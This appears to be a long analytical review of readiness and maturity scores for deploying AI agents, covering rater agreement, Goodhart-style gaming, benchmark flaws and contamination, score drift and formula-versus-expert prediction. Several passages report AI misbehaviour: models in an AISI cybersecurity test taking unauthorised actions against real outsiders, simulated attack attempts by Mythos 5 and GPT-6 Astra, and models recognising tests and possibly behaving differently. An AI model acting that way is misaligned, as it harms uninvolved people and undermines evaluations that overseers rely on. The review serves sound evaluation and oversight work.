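The developers tried the scale on 30 popular agents whose code is public, without running them. For each agent, a program assembled extracts of up to 90,000 characters from the documentation and code, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude used them to rate the 40 capabilities. The extracts came from a median of 11 files per agent, while the median agent had more than 130. The models could abstain when the relevant file seemed to be missing, and a capability with fewer than two accepted ratings counted as unassessed.

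Since nobody ran the agents, none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The judges had not seen the files they needed to give the other 12 a definite level, so the developers report a range for each, such as 0 to 1, and use its lower end as the main result.

A second panel of judges then rated all 30 agents from the same extracts and gave 27 of them the same level as the first panel had. The developers had also compared two panels' ratings of 22 of the agents, one set from before they changed the program that chose the extracts and one from after. Because of the change, the two panels mostly saw different evidence, and only 11 of the 22 levels matched.

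| | Same extracts | Mostly different extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30 | 22 |
| Agents given the same level | 27 | 11 |
| Kappa for levels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Alpha for ratings that both panels gave | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Alpha with "unassessed" as a category | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Alpha can be 0.81, which indicates good agreement, while kappa is 0.09, which is hardly better than chance, because alpha leaves out any capability that only one panel rated. Suppose the first panel sees the file that describes an agent's tools, rates the descriptions 2 and puts the agent at level 1. The second panel's extracts omit that file, so its judges abstain on tool descriptions but otherwise give the same ratings. Alpha is then 1, but without a rating for tool descriptions, the second panel can't determine whether the agent passes the basics gate, so the agent's reported level drops to 0.

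When the extracts changed, the two panels' results differed for 219 of 871 capabilities, and for 116 of those only one panel gave a rating. A level also depends heavily on the nine capabilities that the gates use, so one disagreement about any of these can change the level, though it barely affects an alpha calculated over hundreds of ratings.

Reporting the whole range wouldn't have solved the problem, because the ranges matched for only ten of the 22 agents. Ignoring the unassessed capabilities would have changed 11 of the 30 levels in the main test.

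An organisation that tests agreement by giving every reviewer the same folder of documents will overestimate how consistent its deployment decisions are when different people assemble the folders. A better test would have two people separately collect evidence on the same agent, then compare the final decisions.

The choice of extracts may also affect the score. Agents tended to score higher when the judges could rate more of their capabilities, with a correlation of 0.69. The developers couldn't tell whether this was because better-built agents are also better documented or because some agents happened to get more informative extracts.

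Some gate decisions were unreliable even when the judges saw identical evidence. For "failures surfaced", which concerns whether an agent reports or handles its errors, overall agreement on pass or fail was high (Gwet's AC1 was 0.92). But when one judge rated an agent too low to pass, another agreed only 25% of the time. That figure was 88% for running generated code in isolation and 42% for "untrusted input separated". The latter is one of the least reliable gates, and a retailer worried about planted text would rely on it. As with the ethics flags at NeurIPS, judges could have high overall agreement and still disagree about which cases were bad.

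The agreement between panels is probably also inflated, because all the judges came from one model family and may share errors. No human rated the agents. The developers' software found 99% of the first panel's quoted passages in the files, but nobody has checked whether those passages support the ratings.

### Why thresholds mattered more than weights

The weights had almost no effect on the levels in this test because the score rarely determined an agent's level. Nineteen agents had enough points for at least three stripes, but none got more than two. The safety gate set the level of 20 agents, the basics gate set eight, and the demonstration gate and the score set one each.

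In 2,000 trials, the developers randomly changed the weights, the evidence credits and the number of points per stripe. In a typical trial, the stripes earned by score changed for nine agents, but no trial changed the final level of more than one agent. When they also varied the gates' thresholds, a typical trial changed ten final levels. Lowering the rating that the safety gate requires from 2 to 1 would by itself change 13 final levels.

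An organisation with gates like these should work on the thresholds before the weights. This could change for agents with evidence from test runs, because the demonstration gate would allow them higher levels and the score might then limit which level they reach.

The developers chose the thresholds by their own judgement, without outside experts, and revised the rules after seeing results for these same 30 agents. The previous rules put no agents at level 0, 26 at level 1 and four at level 2. With the same ratings, the revised rules put nine at level 0, 20 at level 1 and one at level 2. *AgentStripes* discloses all this and treats the 30 agents as a development sample, so its levels still need to be tested on agents that did not influence the rules.

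Of the 22 agents that passed the basics gate, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one requirement. If the gate required evidence from code for everything except a documented purpose, 12 of the 30 levels would fall.

### A plan to test prediction

Nobody has compared an AgentStripes level with any outcome. Its developers advise against using a level to accept an agent for deployment or to predict incidents, and suggest using it to decide what to improve or which agents need a closer look. They say that claiming more stripes mean fewer failures would be unsupported until they have completed a validation study.

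Under a published plan for testing readiness scores, researchers would freeze the rules and register their hypotheses before anyone assesses an agent. At least two human experts and model judges from at least two companies would rate each agent. The people measuring the agents' behaviour wouldn't know what levels the agents had been given.

Two of the five hypotheses predict behaviour. One is that agents with higher scores fail less often when testers make their tools and network connections malfunction. The other is that agents that fail the safety gate break more rules under attack than agents with the same score that pass it. Comparing agents with equal scores is useful because it would show whether the gate provides information that the score doesn't. The developers estimate that they need about 145 agents for each type of task to measure the link between scores and failures, and about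 160 in each group for the attack tests.

The plan meets most of the standards that medical researchers set for prediction rules, but its targets are modest. A correlation of 0.3 between scores and failure rates would support the first hypothesis, provided its margin of error excluded zero. If scores and failure rates both follow a bell curve, an agent in the lower half by score would be in the worse half by failure rate only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This might help decide which agents to inspect first, but it would be a poor basis for blocking one. The plan also measures its main outcomes in laboratory tests, and includes incident rates only if suitable data exist.

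### An AUC of 0.98 from 12 configurations

Bousetouane makes a much stronger claim for the ProofAgent Index, which dates from July 2026. The index combines four scores from 0 to 100: behaviour in tests (E), the quality of the agent's context, such as its instructions and tool descriptions (Q), evidence of compliance (C) and governance (G). With equal weights it is a geometric mean,

index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4),

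and a hard block caps it at 64. An agent with at least 65 is "ready with caveats", and one with at least 85 is "ready".

The experiment tested 12 configurations, combining three language models, two fields and two contexts. The bare context had weak instructions, few guardrails and no complete governance profile, while the full context was better on all three. Bousetouane calculated each configuration's index from 25 exchanges designed to trap the agent, then tested the configuration on ten exchanges with different traps. Four configurations passed and eight failed. The index had an AUC of 0.98 for predicting these results, compared with a published 0.80 for the behaviour score alone.

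| Field | Model | Context | E | Q | C | G | Index | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Weak | Bare | 2 | 28 | 55 | 50 | 19.81 | Fail |
| Healthcare | Weak | Bare | 3 | 30 | 56 | 51 | 22.52 | Fail |
| Finance | Middle | Bare | 50 | 38 | 68 | 61 | 52.98 | Fail |
| Healthcare | Middle | Bare | 51 | 40 | 69 | 62 | 54.35 | Fail |
| Finance | Strong | Bare | 51 | 42 | 70 | 63 | 55.44 | Fail |
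| Healthcare | Strong | Bare | 52 | 44 | 71 | 64 | 56.78 | Fail |
| Finance | Weak | Full | 48 | 78 | 82 | 78 | 69.95 | Fail |
| Healthcare | Weak | Full | 52.04 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 80.00 | Fail |
| Finance | Middle | Full | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80.00 | Pass |
| Healthcare | Middle | Full | 99 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 90.63 | Pass |
| Finance | Strong | Full | 99 | 87 | 90 | 88 | 90.88 | Pass |
| Healthcare | Strong | Full | 99 | 89 | 91 | 90 | 92.17 | Pass |

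These scores contradict the claim that the index predicts better than behaviour alone. Every configuration that passed had a behaviour score of at least 96, and every one that failed scored about 52 or less, so the behaviour score separates passes from failures perfectly (AUC 1.00). Several other published figures also differ from the table.

| Predictor | Published AUC | AUC calculated from the table |
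|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (E) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Context (Q) | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean of E and Q | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean of all four | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Index without the cap | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Index with the cap | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The published comparison either contains mistakes or used data other than the scores in the table. With the published scores, adding context, compliance and governance to the behaviour score made the prediction slightly worse.

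The cap can't have improved the AUC either, because it never changed a score. It applied to the six configurations with the bare context, and all of them were already below 57. The apparent gain from 0.97 to 0.98 may be due to rounding. Before rounding, the two configurations at 80.00 score 80.002 and 79.997, and the one that failed has the higher score. That puts one of the 32 pairs in the wrong order, for an AUC of 31/32, or 0.97. After rounding, the pair is tied and counts as half right, which gives 31.5/32, or 0.98.

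A simpler rule would also have predicted every result: a configuration passes if it has the full context and doesn't use the weak model. Anyone could apply this rule before running any tests, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the index. The two fields also had identical results, so the 12 configurations amount to about six different cases, each tested twice. If two of six cases pass, a random score has a one in 15 chance of separating them perfectly from the rest.

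The experiment also cannot show whether compliance and governance evidence predicts anything, because the full context added governance evidence together with better instructions and guardrails. The weak model in healthcare with the full context had the highest context, compliance and governance scores of all 12 configurations, and it failed. Those scores raised its index to 80 even though its behaviour score was 52. This happened even though the index used a geometric mean, which lets high scores offset low ones less than a simple average would.

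An AUC also doesn't show how the index would work as a gate. A pass mark of 65 would let through six configurations, two of which failed the exam. A pass mark of 85 would let through three, all of which passed the exam, but would block another that also passed it.

Using different traps for the exam was good practice, but the same test software, made by Bousetouane's company, supplied the traps and scoring for both parts. The study therefore shows that agents that fall for one set of the software's traps tend to fall for another. This is closer to a test of repeatability than to evidence about failures in use. The software could also miss the same type of failure in both parts.

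Bousetouane also ran 10,000 exchanges with the same 12 configurations. The full context cut the share of exchanges with a defect from 65.7% to 17.8%. For the middle model, the share fell from 49.8% to 0.5%, but for the weak model it fell only from 98.4% to 52.1%. This is evidence that an agent's context matters as well as its model, although it can't show which improvement to the context helped most. The exchanges add little to the test of the index because they cover no new configurations. The models, including the strong one, Llama 4 Maverick, are also well behind those that companies can use now.

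### Expert opinion in place of outcomes

CLEAR is a weighted sum of an AI agent's cost, response time, task success, compliance and consistency. Mehta's November 2025 paper on CLEAR states that the score "better predicts production success" than accuracy alone. The evidence comes from 15 people who lead AI deployments at companies, with an average of 5.9 years' experience. Each examined test results for 40 tasks and rated the agents' readiness on a five-point scale.

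CLEAR scores had a correlation of 0.83 with experts' ratings of readiness. The correlation was 0.41 for task success alone and 0.58 for task success combined with cost. None of the six agents went into production as part of the study, so it provides no evidence about success there. *AgentStripes* more accurately describes the finding as a correlation with experts' ratings.

The result suggests that CLEAR captures much of what experienced people look for. These experts said they valued consistency most, followed by compliance and cost, all of which CLEAR includes and task success alone leaves out. Such a formula could help an organisation apply its experts' standards to hundreds of agents. But a formula may match experts' judgments because it is based on the same mistaken beliefs about what makes agents fail.

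The comparison also puts task success at a disadvantage because the six agents' success rates were so similar, ranging from 68.7% to 74.1%. Their costs varied far more, with the most expensive agent costing 19 times as much per task as the cheapest. If the correlations were calculated across agents, success rates that differed so little would be unlikely to match the ratings closely. They might predict much better among agents whose success rates ranged from 30% to 95%.

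It is also unclear which data points Mehta correlated. In a standard test, the reported correlation of 0.41 with p = 0.03 implies about 28 data points, which doesn't match the six agents, the 15 experts, the 40 tasks per expert or the 600 expert-task pairs. The experts' ratings agreed fairly well, with a reliability of 0.78, but Mehta didn't test whether a CLEAR score stays the same when someone repeats the whole assessment.

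### Proposals without validation

Sure's CAGE-1, the framework with 12 dimensions rated from 0 to 4, has no test results. Its main example is an invented case in which a finance agent receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000, although payments above $50,000 need further approval. With the framework's controls in place, the agent's rating rises to 4 on six of the seven dimensions shown. Sure assigned the ratings both with and without the controls, although one column of the table is headed "Observed difference".

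Sure suggests trying the framework on three to five agents and introducing faults such as outdated documents, missing approvals and unsafe tool calls. The trial would test whether the framework helps people ask the right questions and produces evidence that helps them decide. This would be a sensible first trial, but it couldn't show whether highly rated agents make fewer bad payments.

*Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a separate ladder for each task. It is a prototype from MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. The lowest level, R0, requires promising results on a research benchmark. At R1 an agent can do the task under usual conditions, and at R2 it stays within the task. R3 covers confidentiality, user control and unusual situations, R4 covers attacks, and R5 covers consistent and helpful behaviour.

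Agents have to meet the requirements of one level before testers spend money on the next. This saves effort, because few buyers care whether an agent is secure if it can't do its job, but it leaves testing for attacks until late. In an illustrative table from MLCommons, a fictional agent called BodegaBot scores 90% for capability but 23% for handling unusual situations, so it isn't eligible for security tests. A retailer that bought such an agent anyway would learn nothing from the test results about how it handles planted text. McGregor and colleagues reply that agents which aren't robust, confidential or bounded are usually not secure either. That is plausible, but the order of the levels is based on argument rather than data about which failures come first.

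The prototype includes real results for airline booking, retail orders, phone support and running a vending machine. These results are early evidence for R0 only, and MLCommons itself considers research benchmarks unreliable for real-world decisions. The ladder is meant to help buyers choose a few promising agents to test under their own conditions, not to decide whether an agent should be deployed.

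### The missing link to incidents

The closest evidence of a link between a score and incidents comes from simulations. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing company agents, describes a five-level scale called the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model. Simulated organisations at higher levels had fewer incidents. But the designers of a simulation choose how much each control reduces risk, so this result may largely reflect those choices. The scale also rates organisations rather than agents, so a retailer couldn't use it to decide which of two agents to release.

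*AgentStripes* drew on 600 searches and classified 1,659 records on agents, most of them from 2024 to 2026. It found two other scales that rate individual agents: the MLCommons ladder and the Agent Maturity Compass, an open-source tool with no published validation. None of the maturity, readiness and governance models it examined reported how consistently assessors assign its levels. The search wasn't exhaustive, and companies that run many agents may have unpublished records linking their own reviews to later failures.

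The table compares the published evidence with what a deployment gate would need.

| Work | Agreement | Prediction | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentStripes* | 27 of 30 levels matched with the same evidence, 11 of 22 with mostly different evidence | No test yet, but a detailed plan | None |
| Bousetouane's ProofAgent Index | No test | AUC of 0.98 for an exam in the same test software; the behaviour score alone reaches 1.00 | None |
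| Mehta's CLEAR | Reliability of 0.78 for the experts' ratings; no test of the score | Correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ratings; no deployments | Outside experts gave ratings, but nobody has published a repeat of the study |
| Sure's CAGE-1 | No test | No test | None |
| MLCommons maturity ladder | No test | No test | None |
| Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model | No test | Fewer incidents in simulations | None |

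## What happens when people aim at the score or the agent changes

A score that predicts failure well can stop doing so. People may learn to raise it without improving the agent, or the agent, its tools or its users may change after the review, making even an honest rating out of date. The AgentStripes test could not reveal the first problem, because the developers of its 30 agents had written their documentation before anyone could use it to win stripes. If a level decides whether an agent goes live, some developers will write documentation with the level in mind.

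### How a target loses its meaning

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, said that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). According to the blog post *goodhart as epistemologist*, the money supply had a fairly stable relationship with prices and economic activity, but the relationship broke down when policymakers targeted the money supply to influence the other two.

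The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people use a public statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one American school experiment, contractors whose pay depended on test gains taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

A weighted checklist also gives a team several ways to raise the score without making the agent safer. Suppose the refund agent's documentation had earned 70 instead of 95, which would make its total 74.5. A better manual could add 2.5 points, enough for the agent to pass the gate. To gain the same 2.5 points from security, the team would have to raise that rating from 40 to 50, which might take weeks of work on how the agent handles customers' text. Improving the manual would take less work, but it would not reduce the losses from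 planted text.

A team can raise the score even more easily by rating its own agent generously. Because the weights sum to 1, rating every criterion three points too high adds three points to the total, more than the refund agent's margin of two.

A team can also choose which evidence to show. If an agent has an 85% chance of handling each of 100 test requests correctly, its result will vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The best of five runs will average about 89%. A team that reports only that run adds 1.2 points to the total without reporting any false numbers.

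Finally, developers who know the tests can change the agent just enough to pass them. If they have the list of attack messages, they can block those exact phrases and get a security score of 90, but a customer who words the same trick differently still gets the refund.

### Nursing homes that rated themselves

The star ratings of American nursing homes are a well-measured example of a score that relies on self-reporting. A government website gives each home one to five stars for inspections, staffing and quality of care, as well as an overall rating. The inspection rating comes from state inspectors and the staffing rating from payroll records, but the homes themselves report most of the quality measures, including how many residents suffer a major injury in a fall.

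Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, checked these reports against hospital records from 2011 to 2017. They looked at residents who went to hospital with a severe pressure ulcer (bedsore) or a major injury from a fall and then returned to the same home, which was required to record the event. The 13,179 homes had recorded 60.0% of the 98,669 falls and 67.7% of the 39,894 pressure ulcers.

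Homes that hid or missed most of their falls looked better on the measures they reported themselves:

| | Homes reporting under 50% of falls | Homes reporting over 80% of falls |
|---|---|---|
| Number of homes | 3,928 | 3,813 |
| Falls reported | 33% | 94% |
| Hospital stays for falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published fall measure (lower is better) | 2.63 | 3.71 |
| Quality stars | 3.69 | 3.52 |
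| Inspection stars | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Staffing stars | 2.98 | 3.21 |

The two groups of homes had nearly the same rate of hospital stays for falls, but the published fall measure was 29% lower for the homes that under-reported. Those homes also had slightly higher star ratings for quality, although they did worse on inspections and staffing, which were rated using data from other sources.

The study doesn't show that the homes cheated, since staff may have forgotten to record a fall or recorded it wrongly. For pressure ulcers, the homes that under-reported did slightly better on inspections too, and states that reported more of their falls tended to report fewer of their ulcers, so homes don't divide neatly into honest and dishonest ones. Sanghavi and Chen also had no data from before the star ratings began in 2008, so they couldn't measure how much of the under-reporting the ratings caused.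 But when a rating is based on self-reports, a missing record improves it whatever the reason for the omission. The same would happen if a retailer scored agents on the incidents their own teams log.

### Tests with wrong answers and leaked answers

Test results are harder to embellish than paperwork, but they can still lead to a wrong deployment decision without anyone intending it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, and AI companies widely reported their scores on it to show how well their models could work as software engineers. Each problem comes from a real fix to open-source software. A model reads a description of the bug and changes the code, and the change counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model can't see.

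OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set. Some working changes failed because the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. If none of the flawed problems could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

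The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original corrections or details of the problem text word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a detail that was needed to pass the hidden tests but missing from the description, apparently remembered from the software's release notes.

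OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. The leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct work, and others accepted incomplete work. A gate that relied on the scores could therefore wrongly block some agents and wrongly pass others.

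Public benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because their answers are online. A retailer can avoid that by writing test cases from its customers' complaints, but it should have someone check the expected answers and withhold some cases from the agent's developers.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures this ability, explains that it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognizes the test, or badly because it recognizes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

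The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes an incident of its own in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In July 2026, models being tested for cybersecurity skills took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often they would try to attack an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%.

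The newer Anthropic models also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a behaviour test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the large drop came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

Other evidence suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour less than one might fear. Knecht and colleagues, cited in both *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), found that models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are in a test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. All the models in AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* could reliably distinguish test scenarios from real use when researchers asked them to.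 At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence than good behaviour in ordinary work. If the retailer's attack messages all come from "Test Customer 4" and concern order number 12345, a security rating of 90 may not predict how the agent handles real complaints. More realistic tests should help. AISI found that simulating a company's working environment more closely substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test.

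### When aiming at an item improves the agent

Defenders of checklists can argue that teams should aim at the items. If a checklist gives points for narrow permissions and a team removes the agent's access to card numbers, customers are safer even if the team only wanted the points.

This holds when the work that raises the rating also reduces failures. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish an intervention on something that affects both the goal and the measure from one that changes the measure alone. A firm limit on refunds, built into the payment software, affects both, while a list of blocked phrases copied from the test changes almost nothing but the measure. For each item, the retailer can ask what a team that wanted only the points would do. The item is safe to publish and reward if the easiest way to earn the points is also a real improvement, but not if it is to write another document.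 *AgentStripes* reduces the reward for writing documents by giving documentation half the credit of an assessor's own tests.

Even real improvement can make a score a worse predictor. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose results are correlated. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, they may do better on both tests, but the correlation will probably fall because the pupils now differ less in a skill that both tests require.

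Likewise, if every team adds an off switch because the checklist gives five points for one, every agent becomes safer, but the item no longer distinguishes between them. Agents that used to score 72 now score 77, so the failure rates the retailer previously recorded for each score no longer match. The retailer would do better to require the switch and stop scoring it.

### How scores go out of date

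Clinical prediction models lose accuracy even when nobody manipulates them. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* calls this calibration drift, in which predicted risks gradually stop matching what happens because patients, treatments and the frequency of a disease change. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, soon became outdated because patients' outcomes were improving quickly. The developers of QRISK, another medical risk score, now update it every year with recent data.

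The remedy depends on what has drifted. Many prediction models have the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ,

where p is the probability of failure, each x is a rating, each b is a weight and a sets the general level of risk. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, in which only a changes, from structural drift, in which the weights change too. In that study of intensive-care patients, 15 of 37 risk factors had a different association with death in different years. Yet the model still ranked patients from another period well and mainly over-predicted deaths, so correcting a would have been enough.

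Suppose customers start sharing tricks for getting refunds, and the odds of a serious failure double for every agent. The retailer's earlier failure rates then change as follows:

| Total score | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 70–74 | 9% | 16.5% |
| 75–79 | 6% | 11.3% |
| 80–84 | 4% | 7.7% |
| 85–89 | 2% | 3.9% |

This is level drift. The agents stay in the same order, and the retailer only needs to raise its pass mark from 80 to 85 to keep the risk below 5%. If the tricks instead harmed only agents with weak security, the weight on security would be too low, and a new pass mark would not fix that.

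Using a score can itself cause drift. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* notes that using a model changes which patients doctors see and how those patients' test results relate to outcomes. If the retailer assigns a clerk to every agent with a low security rating, those agents will lose less money, and low security will look harmless in the retailer's records.

### What a model update does to the refund agent's score

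An agent's ratings can also go out of date. A provider may replace the model behind a retailer's service, possibly without the retailer knowing. In the AISI scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack on an outsider, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The 32% figure may overstate the danger, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. Still, a test of GPT-5.5 would have been a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra behaved.

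New tools and new users matter too. An agent that could only refund orders can do different damage once it can also change delivery addresses. If the retailer opens a wholesale service, business customers will send requests that the original tests never covered. Each change affects different items:

| Item | New model | New tool or permission | New users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints handled correctly | Retest | Retest | Retest with their requests |
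| Forbidden refunds under attack | Retest | Retest | Retest with their likely tricks |
| Refund limit in the payment software | Keep | Check whether the tool bypasses it | Check whether it suits their orders |
| Clerk's approval step | Check whether clerks catch the new errors | Check whether it covers the tool | Check the clerks' workload |
| Off switch and audit log | Keep | Check whether they cover the tool | Keep |
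| Named owner | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Description of the agent's behaviour | Rewrite | Rewrite | Review |

After a model update, a checklist item generally stays valid if it concerns something that works the same way whatever the model produces, such as a $50 limit on each refund. Even then, the item may offer less protection than it seems to, because a new model might refund the same customer five times without exceeding the limit on any one refund.

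Suppose the ratings for oversight, monitoring and documentation all still hold after the update, which is a generous assumption. They contribute 40 of the refund agent's 77 points. Task success and security, with a combined weight of 0.55, are now unknown, so the new total could range from 40 to 95. If security is 40 again, the agent needs at least 84 on task success to pass. The retailer can find out whether it passes by repeating only the task success and security tests.

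### Which remedies help

Outside assessors have less reason to be generous, but they need to gather the evidence themselves. If they read only the folder the developers prepared, they will judge the best of five runs like anyone else. They can also miss problems. *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores* cites a National Academies report that found nursing home inspections often miss serious problems in care.

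The same article reports criticism that the inspections, which take place every 9 to 15 months, are so predictable that homes can fix problems before the inspectors arrive. Inspections prompted by complaints are harder to foresee. Peterson, Bowblis and Hyer (2020), in *NH Compare’s Health Deficiency 5-Star Rating*, calculated separate star ratings from the two kinds of inspection for 15,373 homes and found that the ratings were distributed differently. This doesn't prove that surprise makes inspections more accurate, because an inspector following up a complaint also knows where to look. But unannounced tests are easy to run on an agent. The retailer can add a few invented complaints to the live queue each week and cancel any refunds, which makes it harder for the team to prepare and for the model to detect a test.

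Evidence from running the agent is better than evidence from documents, and records kept for another purpose are better still. For example, after 2016 the US government added five measures based on insurance claims to its nursing home ratings. For the refund agent, the equivalent is the payment system's ledger, which contains every refund whether or not the team logged it as a mistake. Test runs lose their value once developers have tuned the agent to them, so the retailer needs to keep adding new cases.

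An expiry date forces a review even when nobody has noticed a change, but the review may come late. If the provider updates the model in the first week of a six-month limit, the score could be wrong for almost all of that time. Retesting after defined changes is more precise, and the retailer can make it more dependable by using a fixed model version where the provider offers one. Some changes will still go unannounced, so it makes sense to have both an expiry date and a list of changes that trigger a retest.

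Regular monitoring can find many of the rest. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, an article on prediction models in cancer care, recommends watching for drift with the statistical methods that factories use for quality control, and planning for recalibration when designing a model. The retailer could send the agent the same 100 requests every day and raise an alarm when it gets 80 or fewer right. If each request has a 90% chance of success, there will be a false alarm about once every 500 days. If an update lowers the chance to 80%, the alarm will go off within three days about 90% of the time.

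The same daily test would be nearly useless for rare failures. If an update raised the rate of forbidden refunds from one in 10,000 requests to one in 1,000, an agent handling 50,000 requests a month would issue about 50 forbidden refunds instead of five, but the daily test would show one only about every ten days. To catch those failures, the retailer has to repeat the full set of attacks after each known change and audit a random sample of real refunds in between.

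## Whether a rough score beats expert judgement

An organisation that drops its readiness score still has to decide whether to deploy each agent, probably by having experienced people read and discuss the evidence. Committees are unreliable too, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, so even a flawed score may be better. Researchers have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

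### Meehl's comparison

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the two methods. In the clinical method, people think about the facts of a case and sometimes discuss them. In the mechanical method, they apply a fixed procedure such as an equation. A board that reads the refund agent's file and votes is using the clinical method, even if its members are highly technical.

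One of the earliest studies tested a checklist with a pass mark. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would offend again. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had held a job, and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess then compared a pass mark of ten points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists.

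| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Checklist | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the checklist gave a prediction for every man.

Later studies mostly had similar results. According to Recht, a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 predictions. The mechanical method was more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two methods were within about five points in 48%, and clinical judgement was clearly better in less than 6%. A second meta-analysis, from 2006, covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured clinical judgement. A formula is therefore about as likely to match the experts as to beat them, and is seldom less accurate.

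Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition if people judge predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose 100 agents have identical ratings and six of them fail. A common penalty for a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of failure and y is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. If a share q of the agents fail, predicting p for all of them gives an average penalty of

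q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p equals q. Predicting 6% for every agent gives 0.0564. A reviewer who has a hunch about half of them, and predicts 12% for those and 0% for the rest, gets 0.0600 if the hunch has nothing to do with failure. The reviewer can do better than the formula only by knowing something that the ratings leave out.

This argument supports formulas that use recorded failure rates, but not the weights in most readiness scores, which somebody chose in a meeting.

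### Dawes's equal weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) provides better support for such scores. It compared human judges with formulas whose weights were not fitted to outcomes. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the actual outcomes.

| Prediction | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
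| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights beat the average judge in all four cases, as long as each weight had the right sign. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same ratings tend to rise and fall together. If X and Y are two unrelated ratings with the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.93.

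It drops to 0.50 if X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, which could happen with agents. Strict safeguards may stop forged claims but also make an agent reject honest ones, so security would rise as task success fell. The retailer would then have to choose its weights more carefully.

Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. In the table, fitted weights do better only in the largest study. A retailer with 12 criteria would probably do better with equal weights if it has followed fewer than about 180 agents. It should first standardise each criterion by subtracting the average rating and dividing by the standard deviation. Otherwise, the criterion with the widest spread would dominate the sum.

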